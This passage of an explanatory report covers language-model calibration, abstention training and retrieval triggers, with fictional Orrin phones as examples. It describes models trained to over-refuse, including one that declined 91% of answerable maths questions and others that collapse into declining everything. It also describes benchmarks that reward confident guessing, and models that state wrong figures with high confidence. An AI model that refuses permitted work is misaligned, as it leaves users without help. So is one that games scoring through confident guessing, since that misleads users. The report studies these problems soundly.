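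The explanation covers only questions like those in the training data. Training never penalized the model for getting a post-cutoff product's capacity wrong, so it had no chance to correct the model's confidence about that number. A base model that is well calibrated on older phones could therefore be badly calibrated on the Orrin 9.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained to produce preferred answers was not. The theory doesn't cover this further training, which rewards preferred answers instead of accurate probabilities.

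*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. It uses multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and takes the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for four of the paper's six models.

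| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |

Across all six models, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

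The same researchers found that models overrate their own answers. They showed a model a question and an answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Average confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they measured it, when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

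A shopper could do the equivalent by opening a new conversation and writing, "Someone told me the Orrin 9 has a 5,000 mAh battery. How likely is that to be right?" The answer would probably show less false confidence than the answer to a follow-up question in the original conversation. But nobody seems to have tried this with products, and asking this way doesn't give the model any more information about the phone.

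A model's stated confidence may indicate whether it will stand by an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then in a separate step showed each model its answer and let it either submit the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

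To measure the difference, Kumaran calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. For four models without extended reasoning, the result was 51–68% using stated confidence and 62–80% using token probabilities. When he removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, the rest barely predicted correctness but still predicted the decision. If a model's stated confidence in a battery capacity is 90%, the model will probably not withdraw the figure, but that confidence is weaker evidence that the figure is right.

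Asking a model to state its confidence in words may be more reliable than asking for a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results mostly agree. In the chat format, five of their six models had a higher calibration error with percentages than with phrases such as "somewhat high".

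### Estimating a number and recalling one

FermiEval, LifeEval and QuantSightBench all test models on numbers they must estimate. A phone's battery capacity is a fact that a model either has or hasn't learned, so the results apply differently to the three Orrin phones.

Tests of estimation are of little use in judging how sure the model should be about the Orrin 7, because it only has to recall 4,600. They are more relevant to the Orrin 9, since any figure the model gives for that phone is in effect an estimate based on other phones. But the tests use questions that openly call for an estimate, while a question about a phone's battery suggests there is an exact figure to remember. A familiar product name can also suppress the model's tendency to decline to answer. Its overconfidence about the Orrin 9 could therefore be worse than these benchmarks indicate.

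Answering a question about the Orrin 8's battery capacity combines recall and estimation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to exactly 4,850 mAh and spreads the other 40% evenly between 4,600 and 5,100. Its 90% range would run from about 4,660 to 5,040. That range is correct, but it doesn't show that one figure is far more likely than any other. For a product released near the training cutoff, giving both the most likely figure with its probability and a range would be more informative than giving either alone.

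*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that comes closest to testing how well models estimate an unknown specification from related knowledge. The researchers filtered public datasets by random conditions to produce 178 statistics, most of which are unlikely to appear in any training text, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Models had to give each estimate as a full probability distribution. The researchers calculated that these estimates were about as informative as a sample of five real cases. Models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

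Some tests of exact numeric recall don't measure confidence. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for figures in Norwegian law on a given date, such as tax rates and student support, and counted only the exact value as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.7% of 880 questions right. Another 6.5% of its answers were older values of the same figure. Of its 408 other wrong answers, 359 were values that do not appear in the provision's recorded history.

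Opus 5.5 got 70.8% of percentages right but only 32.9% of amounts of money, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar gap. This may be partly because percentages in law are often short and round, while an amount in kroner can have five or six digits. Prices may likewise be harder to recall than core counts. If so, and if confidence responds to difficulty as weakly as it did in LifeEval, models would be most overconfident about prices.

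Nicolaysen also examined whether models give outdated values more often for figures that changed after their cutoff. In a second run with eight models, the rate of outdated values was 17.8 points higher for those figures. But when he counted only one older value per question as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. He does not consider the result robust.

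Numbers seem to be harder for models than for people in other settings too. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), models did relatively badly on Japanese quiz questions with answers written in numerals, while people did only slightly worse on those than on the quiz as a whole. This result is also about accuracy, not calibration. No published results appear to compare calibration between numeric answers and names, or between products launched before and after a cutoff.

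Results on recall in general are mixed. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lower calibration errors on trivia than on logic problems, where the errors reached 48 and 47 points. But trivia questions mostly concern well-known facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models make more errors on rarer subjects without a proportional drop in confidence. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models from several developers gave high confidence to wrong answers when the prompt asked for a best guess and a percentage. Low percentages came almost only with answers that already admitted not knowing, so the percentage added little information.

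A model may assign especially high confidence to a figure copied from a product's predecessor. *Popular but Wrong* measured confidence by token probabilities and found that it averaged 76.5% for wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players. For films and songs, confidence in a wrong answer was usually higher if the answer appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles. These answers were names, but the Orrin 8's battery capacity, 4,850 mAh, also appears often with the word "Orrin". A model that wrongly gives the Orrin 9 that capacity could therefore assign it higher confidence than it would a figure based on phones in general.

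### Correcting ranges with conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment widens a model's ranges by an amount learned from its past misses. Epstein and colleagues describe a common version. Suppose that someone has the true battery capacities of 99 phones and asks the model for a 90% range for each one. For every phone, they calculate how far the true capacity y lies outside the range from L to U:

s = max(L − y, y − U)

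If the range is 4,700–4,900 and the true capacity is 4,930, s is 30. If the true capacity is inside the range, s is zero or negative. They then sort the values of s from lowest to highest and take the one in position

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

where n is the number of phones. With 99 phones and 90% confidence, k is 90. If the 90th value is 40 mAh, they widen every new range by 40 mAh at both ends, so 4,700–4,900 becomes 4,660–4,940.

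This works even if the model's own ranges are poor. If the next phone comes from the same source as the 99, its s is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 phones. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th value, and if so, the widened range contains the true capacity. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that no order of the 100 phones is more likely than any other.

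FermiEval met this condition because its calibration and test questions came from the same collection. The adjustment raised the coverage of 99% ranges to 99%, and Epstein and colleagues report that it cut the Winkler score by 54%. In their detailed results, the score fell more at higher confidence levels, by an average of 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges.

A correction fitted on older phones has no such guarantee for the Orrin 9. The model's training data covers the older phones well, so most of its ranges for them are accurate and the correction is small. Its ranges for phones launched after the cutoff are guesses, and the misses are likely to be larger. The new phone is therefore more likely to fall near the end of the order, and the argument for the guarantee fails. In the example, the widened range of 4,660–4,940 mAh still falls 260 mAh short of the true 5,200 mAh. If only half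 of post-cutoff phones had misses of 40 mAh or less, coverage for them would be 50%, however well the correction worked on the older ones.

No one seems to have measured this on products, but related tests show that the condition breaks easily. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the type of question the same and changed only settings such as the randomness of the model's answers and the numerical precision of its parameters. Tests with matching settings could still greatly overstate the coverage users would get. *Split the Labor* (2026) concerns a prediction system rather than factual questions, and reports that a different kind of correction, fitted on earlier data, slightly worsened the results for a later period.

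One fix is to give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the wording of questions, and it achieves better coverage than the standard method when the test questions come from different subjects than the calibration questions. Wording may be a poor guide for phones, because "What is the battery capacity of the Orrin 7?" is almost identical to the same question about the Orrin 9, even though the model has learned only one of the answers.

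It would probably be better to calibrate on phones launched after the model's training cutoff. By January 2026, the capacities of phones launched since August 2025 are public, and they are not in the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of July. A 90% correction needs at least 9 such phones and a 99% correction at least 99, because with fewer, k would exceed the number of phones. Coverage could still drift as later phones became less like those in the sample, and the guarantee would apply to phones on average rather than to any particular phone. If the correction were 350 mAh, the range for the Orrin 9 would become 4,350–5,250 mAh. That range contains the phone's true capacity but also those of the Orrin 7 and Orrin 8, so a buyer could not use it to determine whether the new phone has the larger battery.

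## Training models to decline

A buyer learns little more from a range wide enough to cover all three Orrin phones than from "I don't know." A model could decline to answer instead, but the usual ways of testing models give developers little reason to train them to decline.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" gets the same zero as a mistake. On the tenth, WildBench, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

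If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a model with a 5% chance of guessing the Orrin 9's battery capacity correctly scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by declining. Guessing raises the average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. A developer that chooses between versions of a model by their benchmark scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

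The incentive changes if wrong answers cost points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). The model should therefore answer only above 50% confidence if k is 1, above 75% if k is 3 and above 90% if k is 9. To set a threshold of t, a test needs a penalty of t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.

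The table applies the rule to the three Orrin phones, with assumed probabilities that the model's best guess at the battery capacity is right.

| Phone | Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin 7 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Orrin 8 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Orrin 9 | 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

The model should always answer about the Orrin 7, and it should decline to answer about the Orrin 9 under either penalty. For the Orrin 8, the right choice depends on how much a mistake matters. Someone who is just curious might accept a 60% chance of the right figure, but someone ordering a replacement battery probably would not.

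Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold and the penalty in each question. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that guesses more often does better when the penalty is small, while a model that declines more often does better when it is large. If the question states both, a single model can do best at every threshold by declining more often when the threshold is higher.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 80% sure of the Orrin 8's capacity but such answers are right only 60% of the time, it will answer when k is 3 and lose 0.6 points on average. Post-trained models are often overconfident in this way, so penalizing wrong answers in the test does not by itself make them decline when they should.

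### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark with a penalty of 1. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, each with a short, exact answer. Models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The two main measures are

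score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not answer correctly, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of all its answers were wrong.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers and Haiku about 22. Haiku had the better overall score, although it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

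Current models do much better. In the November 1, 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate among leading developers' models (4%), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score (54). Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not comparable with those from 2025.

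The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models responded to every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining about 70% of the time. Argon is not among the three models with the highest scores, which implies that its accuracy was below 50%. A model can also easily get a low hallucination rate by declining every question. Its hallucination rate and score would both be zero, and that score would have placed it fourth of 36 models in 2025.

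Accuracy matters more for a question about the Orrin 7, and the hallucination rate matters more for one about the Orrin 9. However, the benchmark's six fields do not include consumer products, and fewer than 2% of the original questions had answers that first became public in 2025. The benchmark's hallucination rates are also probably lower than in ordinary use, because shoppers rarely tell a model that it may decline to answer.

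### Fine-tuning on questions the model fails

*R-Tuning* is an early method of teaching models to decline. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it as a two-stage process in which developers first find the questions a model answers incorrectly, then fine-tune it on a set of questions with "I don't know" as the target answer for those it got wrong. In the original experiments, *R-Tuning* (2023) made models with 3 to 13 billion parameters much more accurate on the questions they did not decline.

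The labels have to match what the model knows. "I don't know" is a good answer to a question about the Orrin 8's battery capacity if the model never learned it, but that label teaches a model that did learn the figure to withhold it. Developers therefore have to repeat the first stage for each new model.

Numeric attributes make it harder to identify which questions a model can't answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the model answer each question 256 times and labelled the question as unknown only if every answer was wrong. If a model that knows nothing about the Orrin 9 guesses its correct battery capacity, 5,200 mAh, 2% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or over 99%. This test would therefore nearly always count the question as known. For battery capacities and core counts, it would be safer to count a question as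 known only if the model answers correctly in most of its attempts.

### Rewarding and penalising answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wei and colleagues used a common form of it in which the model answers each question several times. The training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

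advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes a response more likely when its reward is above the average for its group, which is the set of responses sampled for the same question. If right answers score 1 and everything else scores −1, the model learns nothing from a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, because they all get the same reward. If refusals score 0 instead, they score higher than the wrong answers in that group and become more common. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one refusal, the average reward is 0.25, so the refusal becomes less common. The same reward can therefore train a model to decline questions it always fails and to answer those it often gets right.

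Wei and colleagues compared this reward with other kinds of training. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without retrieved text.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% |
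| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% |

With the three-level reward, the model made less than half as many errors as the original model and gave almost as many right answers. After fine-tuning on correct answers alone, the model never declined to answer.

The reward for "I don't know" also sets the confidence threshold for answering. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining r, then answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the probability of being correct is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tested three values of r on questions that came with retrieved text.

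| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper recommends the middle value because it gives the largest margin of right answers over wrong ones. But that measure gives refusals zero credit, so it favours the reward that does the same. A developer that cared more about avoiding wrong specifications could reasonably choose the value in the last row.

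Two other experiments had similar results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters learned to decline 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things. It mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and lost less than 15% of its right answers.

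### When a model learns to decline everything

A penalty that would guide a perfectly rational test-taker can affect a model in training very differently. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) traces the threshold rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow and proves that training on it can make a model stop answering even questions it could answer correctly.

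If a model would lose points by answering every training question, training can make it decline even questions it would probably get right. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are about unfamiliar phones, and the model answers 20% of these correctly. The other 20 are about familiar phones, and it answers 95% of these correctly. Its average accuracy is 35%, so if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, it loses an average of 0.3 points per question by answering everything. Ideally, it would learn to answer only the 20 questions about familiar phones. But if the same internal components control the decision for both groups, the losses on unfamiliar phones also make it less willing to answer questions about familiar ones.

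Once a model has almost stopped answering, training can hardly reverse the change. If P is the probability that it answers, the pressure from rewards contains the factor P(1 − P), which falls from 0.25 at P = 50% to about 0.001 at P = 0.1%. Developers usually add a second pressure, called an anchor, that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that the anchor contains the same factor, so it is also very weak when it is needed to restore answering.

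The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and training questions chosen to create the problem. Within ten training steps, the model's typical probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. When forced to answer those questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without rewards for the difficult questions, the model kept answering. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

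The formula for the advantage can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If 15 of 16 attempts are refusals and the other is a wrong answer, that answer's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the one answer is right instead, its advantage is about 3.9. So when a model rarely answers, training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%. It would encourage a guess about the Orrin 8's battery with a 60% chance of being right, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

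These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues' success, since Wei's team used a penalty of 1 and may have trained on easier questions. Che and colleagues also tested a simplified setting, in which the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. But *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with the ordinary reward of 1, 0 or −1. Early in training, most of the groups that affect refusals contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the model learns to decline before it has found the right answers. A training set mainly about new products would carry the same risk.

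### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of training a model to choose between answering and declining, developers can train it to always answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about the Orrin 8 and reports 60%, its average reward is 0.36. If it claims to be certain, the average is only 0.20. With honest confidence, the average reward is always p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

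Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text, which did not always contain the necessary information. Their reward cut the calibration error to 3 points, from 37 with a reward for correctness alone, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On six other question sets, including one of obscure facts, the error averaged 21 points, compared with 46 when the model was trained for correctness alone. An error of 21 points is still too large for a reliable 75% threshold.

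Asking a model to think about its uncertainty worked less well than the reward. Such a prompt reduced the calibration error of the model trained only for correctness by only 3 points, from 37 to 34.

Che and colleagues recommend this approach to avoid the collapse. Since the model always answers during training, it can't learn to refuse everything, and the developer chooses the threshold afterwards. A developer could require 50% confidence for a phone's weight and 90% for its charger's voltage without retraining the model. Che and colleagues give correctness more weight than calibration, because a model rewarded only for calibration can learn to give a worse answer to a hard question and truthfully report low confidence.

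In testing, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. However, the confidence was read from the model's internal activity, and the test did not cover whether a confidence figure in the model's written answer would work as well.

### Questions with dates and missing answers

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions about facts that change over time. They used TimeQA, a dataset of more than 20,000 questions with long passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage. For example, when asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom the dataset lists as her husband from 1968 to 1974.

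The trained models answered from the supplied text rather than from memory. Zhou and colleagues also gave the questions alone to some models without this training. GPT-4o matched the reference answer exactly on 21.6% of the easier questions without the passage and 40.0% with it. The study therefore mainly concerns whether a model notices that a text lacks the answer. The equivalent for products is a search that returns pages about the Orrin 8 but none about the Orrin 9.

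A model with 1.5 billion parameters was first fine-tuned on worked reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, a correct answer earned up to 2, and any mistake or unnecessary refusal earned 0. Using the right format earned a small bonus. The model scored 43.4% on the easier questions and 35.8% on the harder ones, ahead of GPT-4o on both but slightly behind OpenAI's o4-mini.

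Its ability to decline depended heavily on the training questions.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Correctly declined | Unanswerable but answered | Answerable but declined | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 123 | 199 | 228 | 43.4% |
| 50% | 322 | 0 | 2,544 | 11.2% |

When trained on the original mix, the model declined only 38% of the unanswerable questions. When trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, it declined every question in the test. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model can learn to always decline faster than it can learn to read the passage. They made the balanced mix by removing answerable questions, so the smaller training set may also have contributed.

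The reward itself favours answering. If there is a 50% chance that the passage contains no answer and a 30% chance that the model's answer is right, declining earns 0.5 points on average and answering earns 0.6. A wrong answer scores no lower than an unnecessary refusal. A penalty for wrong answers might have helped with the original mix, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

The training did not transfer well. On a separate reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions, the small model correctly declined 1,266 before training and only 11 after reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions. Before training, it had also declined 1,047 answerable questions, so it was already poor at judging which questions to decline. Ordinary fine-tuning raised a larger model's correct refusals from 193 to 1,062, but also raised its unnecessary refusals from 19 to 330. A model that learned to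 decline questions about video games or historical dates could therefore still invent phone specifications.

### What training to decline can cost

The most obvious drawback is that the model may refuse questions it could answer. After R-Tuning on factual questions, a model that Wei and colleagues tested declined 91.3% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model seems to have learned to say "I don't know" in general, rather than only when it doesn't know the answer.

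Models can also pick up misleading cues. If most of the products for which the training answer is "I don't know" launched in 2025, a model could learn to decline whenever a question mentions that year. It would then decline to give the Orrin 8's battery capacity when the question mentions 2025, even if it had learned the figure, but might still answer a question about the Orrin 9 that mentions no date. GPT-5 tends to disclaim financial figures it could identify, which fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that its training caused this.

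Wording can have a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues put one example of an unanswerable question in the prompt, a small model declined more unanswerable questions but also more answerable ones. Training sets for products should therefore use the same wording to ask about obscure older phones that the model doesn't know and recent phones that it does.

Fine-tuning a model on the missing specifications can make it more likely to invent others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how many fine-tuning examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned those examples more slowly than the ones that agreed with what it already knew, and its tendency to make things up rose in proportion as it learned them. One explanation comes from the finding that models answer unfamiliar questions in the style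 of unfamiliar training examples. A model fine-tuned on exact battery capacities for phones it has never read about may learn to give exact capacities for any unfamiliar phone.

A later study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), cites evidence that newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts. A developer that fine-tuned a model on the Orrin 9's 5,200 mAh battery capacity might therefore find the model giving that number for other phones. Both effects are reasons to stop fine-tuning before the model has memorised the new facts, or to supply those facts through search.

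Training for reasoning can also make models worse at declining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but often don't decline to answer it.

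If so, the problem is partly caused by what training rewards, which developers can change. Gemini 4 Argon achieved its 4% hallucination rate at a high reasoning setting, so a model can combine strong reasoning with frequent abstention. The tests differ too much to show whether the problem that *AbstentionBench* reported has disappeared.

### Answers between a figure and a refusal

A model can often truthfully tell a shopper something more helpful than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't account for the size of errors or the many other ways to express uncertainty, such as leaving out a doubtful detail.

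The threshold rule can also apply to less precise answers. In the earlier example, a model assigns a 60% probability to the Orrin 8 having a capacity of exactly 4,850 mAh and spreads the rest evenly between 4,600 and 5,100 mAh. With a 75% threshold, it should not state the exact figure, but it could give a range of 4,700 to 5,000 mAh, which has a probability of 84%. A test that rewarded such answers would also need to penalise wide ranges, as the Winkler score does.

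For the Orrin 9, the model could say that it has no battery figure for the phone but that the Orrin 8 has a 4,850 mAh battery. This answer is true and gives the buyer a starting point, without claiming that the Orrin 9 has the same capacity. The model still has to know the older figure, since some refusals in *PhantomBench* contained invented facts about related things.

Current tests give developers little reason to train for this. The grading instructions for *AA-Omniscience* treat an admission of ignorance followed by a guess as "not attempted", so the helpful answer about the Orrin 8 would probably score zero, the same as "I don't know". R-Tuning likewise uses a refusal as the target for every question the model gets wrong. A benchmark for products could give partial credit for a correct figure from an earlier model if the answer clearly states which phone the figure belongs to.

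## When a model looks a figure up and how it uses what it finds

If a model has no battery figure for the Orrin 9, it can at best offer the Orrin 8's from memory. With a search tool, it could find the right figure. Whether it searches depends on the retrieval trigger, which is whatever makes a system look for information rather than answer from memory.

The Orrin 8 is a harder test for a lookup trigger than the Orrin 9. The model was trained on a few pages about the Orrin 8, so the name is familiar, and in the earlier example it gives the correct 4,850 mAh a probability of 60%. A trigger that fires only when the model has no information about a product would miss this case.

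### Kinds of retrieval trigger

| Trigger | What goes in | What decides | How it can fail on the Orrin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always searching | The question | Nothing, because every question leads to a search | Many of the results are about the Orrin 7 |
| A rule in the system prompt | The rule and the question | The model's reading of the rule | The question doesn't seem to fall under the rule |
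| A classifier | The question, or data about the product | A separate program, or the model's answer to a yes-or-no question | The phone counts as well known |
| Low confidence | The probabilities of the tokens in a draft answer | A threshold | The model drafts a wrong figure with high probability |
| A learned search policy | The conversation so far | Habits from reinforcement learning | Memory was right often enough in training |

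A system that always searches never misses a search it needs, but the results may not help. *RetrievalQA* (Zhang, Fang and Chen, 2024) contains 1,271 questions that GPT-4 could not answer from memory, covering recent news and rarely mentioned subjects. GPT-3.5 got only 38.2% of them right even when it searched for every one. For the other questions, either the pages lacked the answer or the model failed to use it. Both the model and the search methods are now old, but a search for a six-week-old phone could still return mostly pages about its predecessor.

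Rules in a system prompt can reduce the number of searches by limiting them to certain questions. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models with a rule that allowed searches only for "current, real-time information" or "obscure facts you do not know". That rule clearly covers a phone's price today. The Orrin 8's battery capacity is not real-time information, and a model that has read a little about the phone may not classify the figure as unknown.

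Developers publish few of the rules they use, and Anthropic's published prompts don't cover chats with web search. Anthropic's rule against giving doses of children's medicine from memory is still a useful example, because it applies to a kind of number, regardless of how sure Claude is. A similar rule requiring a search for every product specification would cover the Orrin 8, but it would also cause needless searches about the Orrin 7.

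A classifier sorts questions before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues describe an early system that searched whenever a subject's popularity on Wikipedia fell below a threshold. This rule could fail badly for a new phone, which may attract many readers in its launch month even though the training data contains little about it.

The model itself can also judge whether a question needs a search. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether it needed to search, it answered yes for only 49.3% of the questions, although all of them required it. GPT-4 answered yes for 67.6% of a smaller sample. The models answered yes more often for questions about recent news than for questions about rarely mentioned subjects, and the Orrin 8 is to some extent both recent and rarely mentioned. Adding today's date to the prompt raised the average share of yes answers across five models from 65.8% to 72.4%,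 and adding four worked examples as well raised it to 80.6%. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on these questions, so the figures show only how often models miss a needed search.

According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT can show product options when a question suggests shopping intent. "What is the Orrin 8's battery capacity?" might not prompt ChatGPT to do so, since an owner could ask it as easily as a buyer.

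### Searching when the model is unsure

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which uses the model's token probabilities to decide when to search. The model first drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise the system searches, and the model writes the sentence again with the results in its input. Raising θ makes searches more frequent, from none at θ = 0 to one for every sentence at θ = 1.

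The draft can also serve as the search query, but a wrong draft could bring up misleading pages. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Jiang and colleagues therefore remove the low-probability words from the query or turn them into a question. For the Orrin 8, "Orrin 8 battery capacity" is a better query than "Orrin 8 4,600 mAh", which would match reviews of the Orrin 7.

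FLARE can also miss uncertain numbers because it checks each token separately. Suppose a model writes 4850 one digit at a time and gives each digit a probability of 0.85. With θ at 0.8, no digit triggers a search, but the probability of the whole number is only 0.85⁴, or about 52%. A system for product specifications should multiply the probabilities of all the digits and compare the result with the threshold.

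The right threshold is also hard to find. *RetrievalQA* includes results for Self-RAG, a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained to produce a special token when it needs to search. It ran a search for every question when the threshold for that token was 0.25, for 23% of questions at 0.5, and for none at 0.75.

Even a well-chosen threshold works only if low probability reliably indicates missing knowledge, as Jiang and colleagues assume. If the Orrin 7's figure overshadows the Orrin 8's, the model may draft 4,600 with 95% probability and never search.

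### Learning when to search

Reinforcement learning can train a model to choose between memory and search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes training that rewards correct answers and penalises retrieval. The model then learns to search only when the improvement in its answers outweighs the penalty.

However, a simple penalty on the number of searches can train a model to skip searches it needs. *AdaSearch* (2025) points out that a search count doesn't distinguish necessary searches from redundant ones. A model that cuts its searches from 100 to 50 may have dropped redundant lookups of the Orrin 7 or necessary lookups of the Orrin 8. *AdaSearch* instead trains the model to answer from memory, to answer with search and to decide explicitly whether it needs to search, with rewards based on the outcome of each task.

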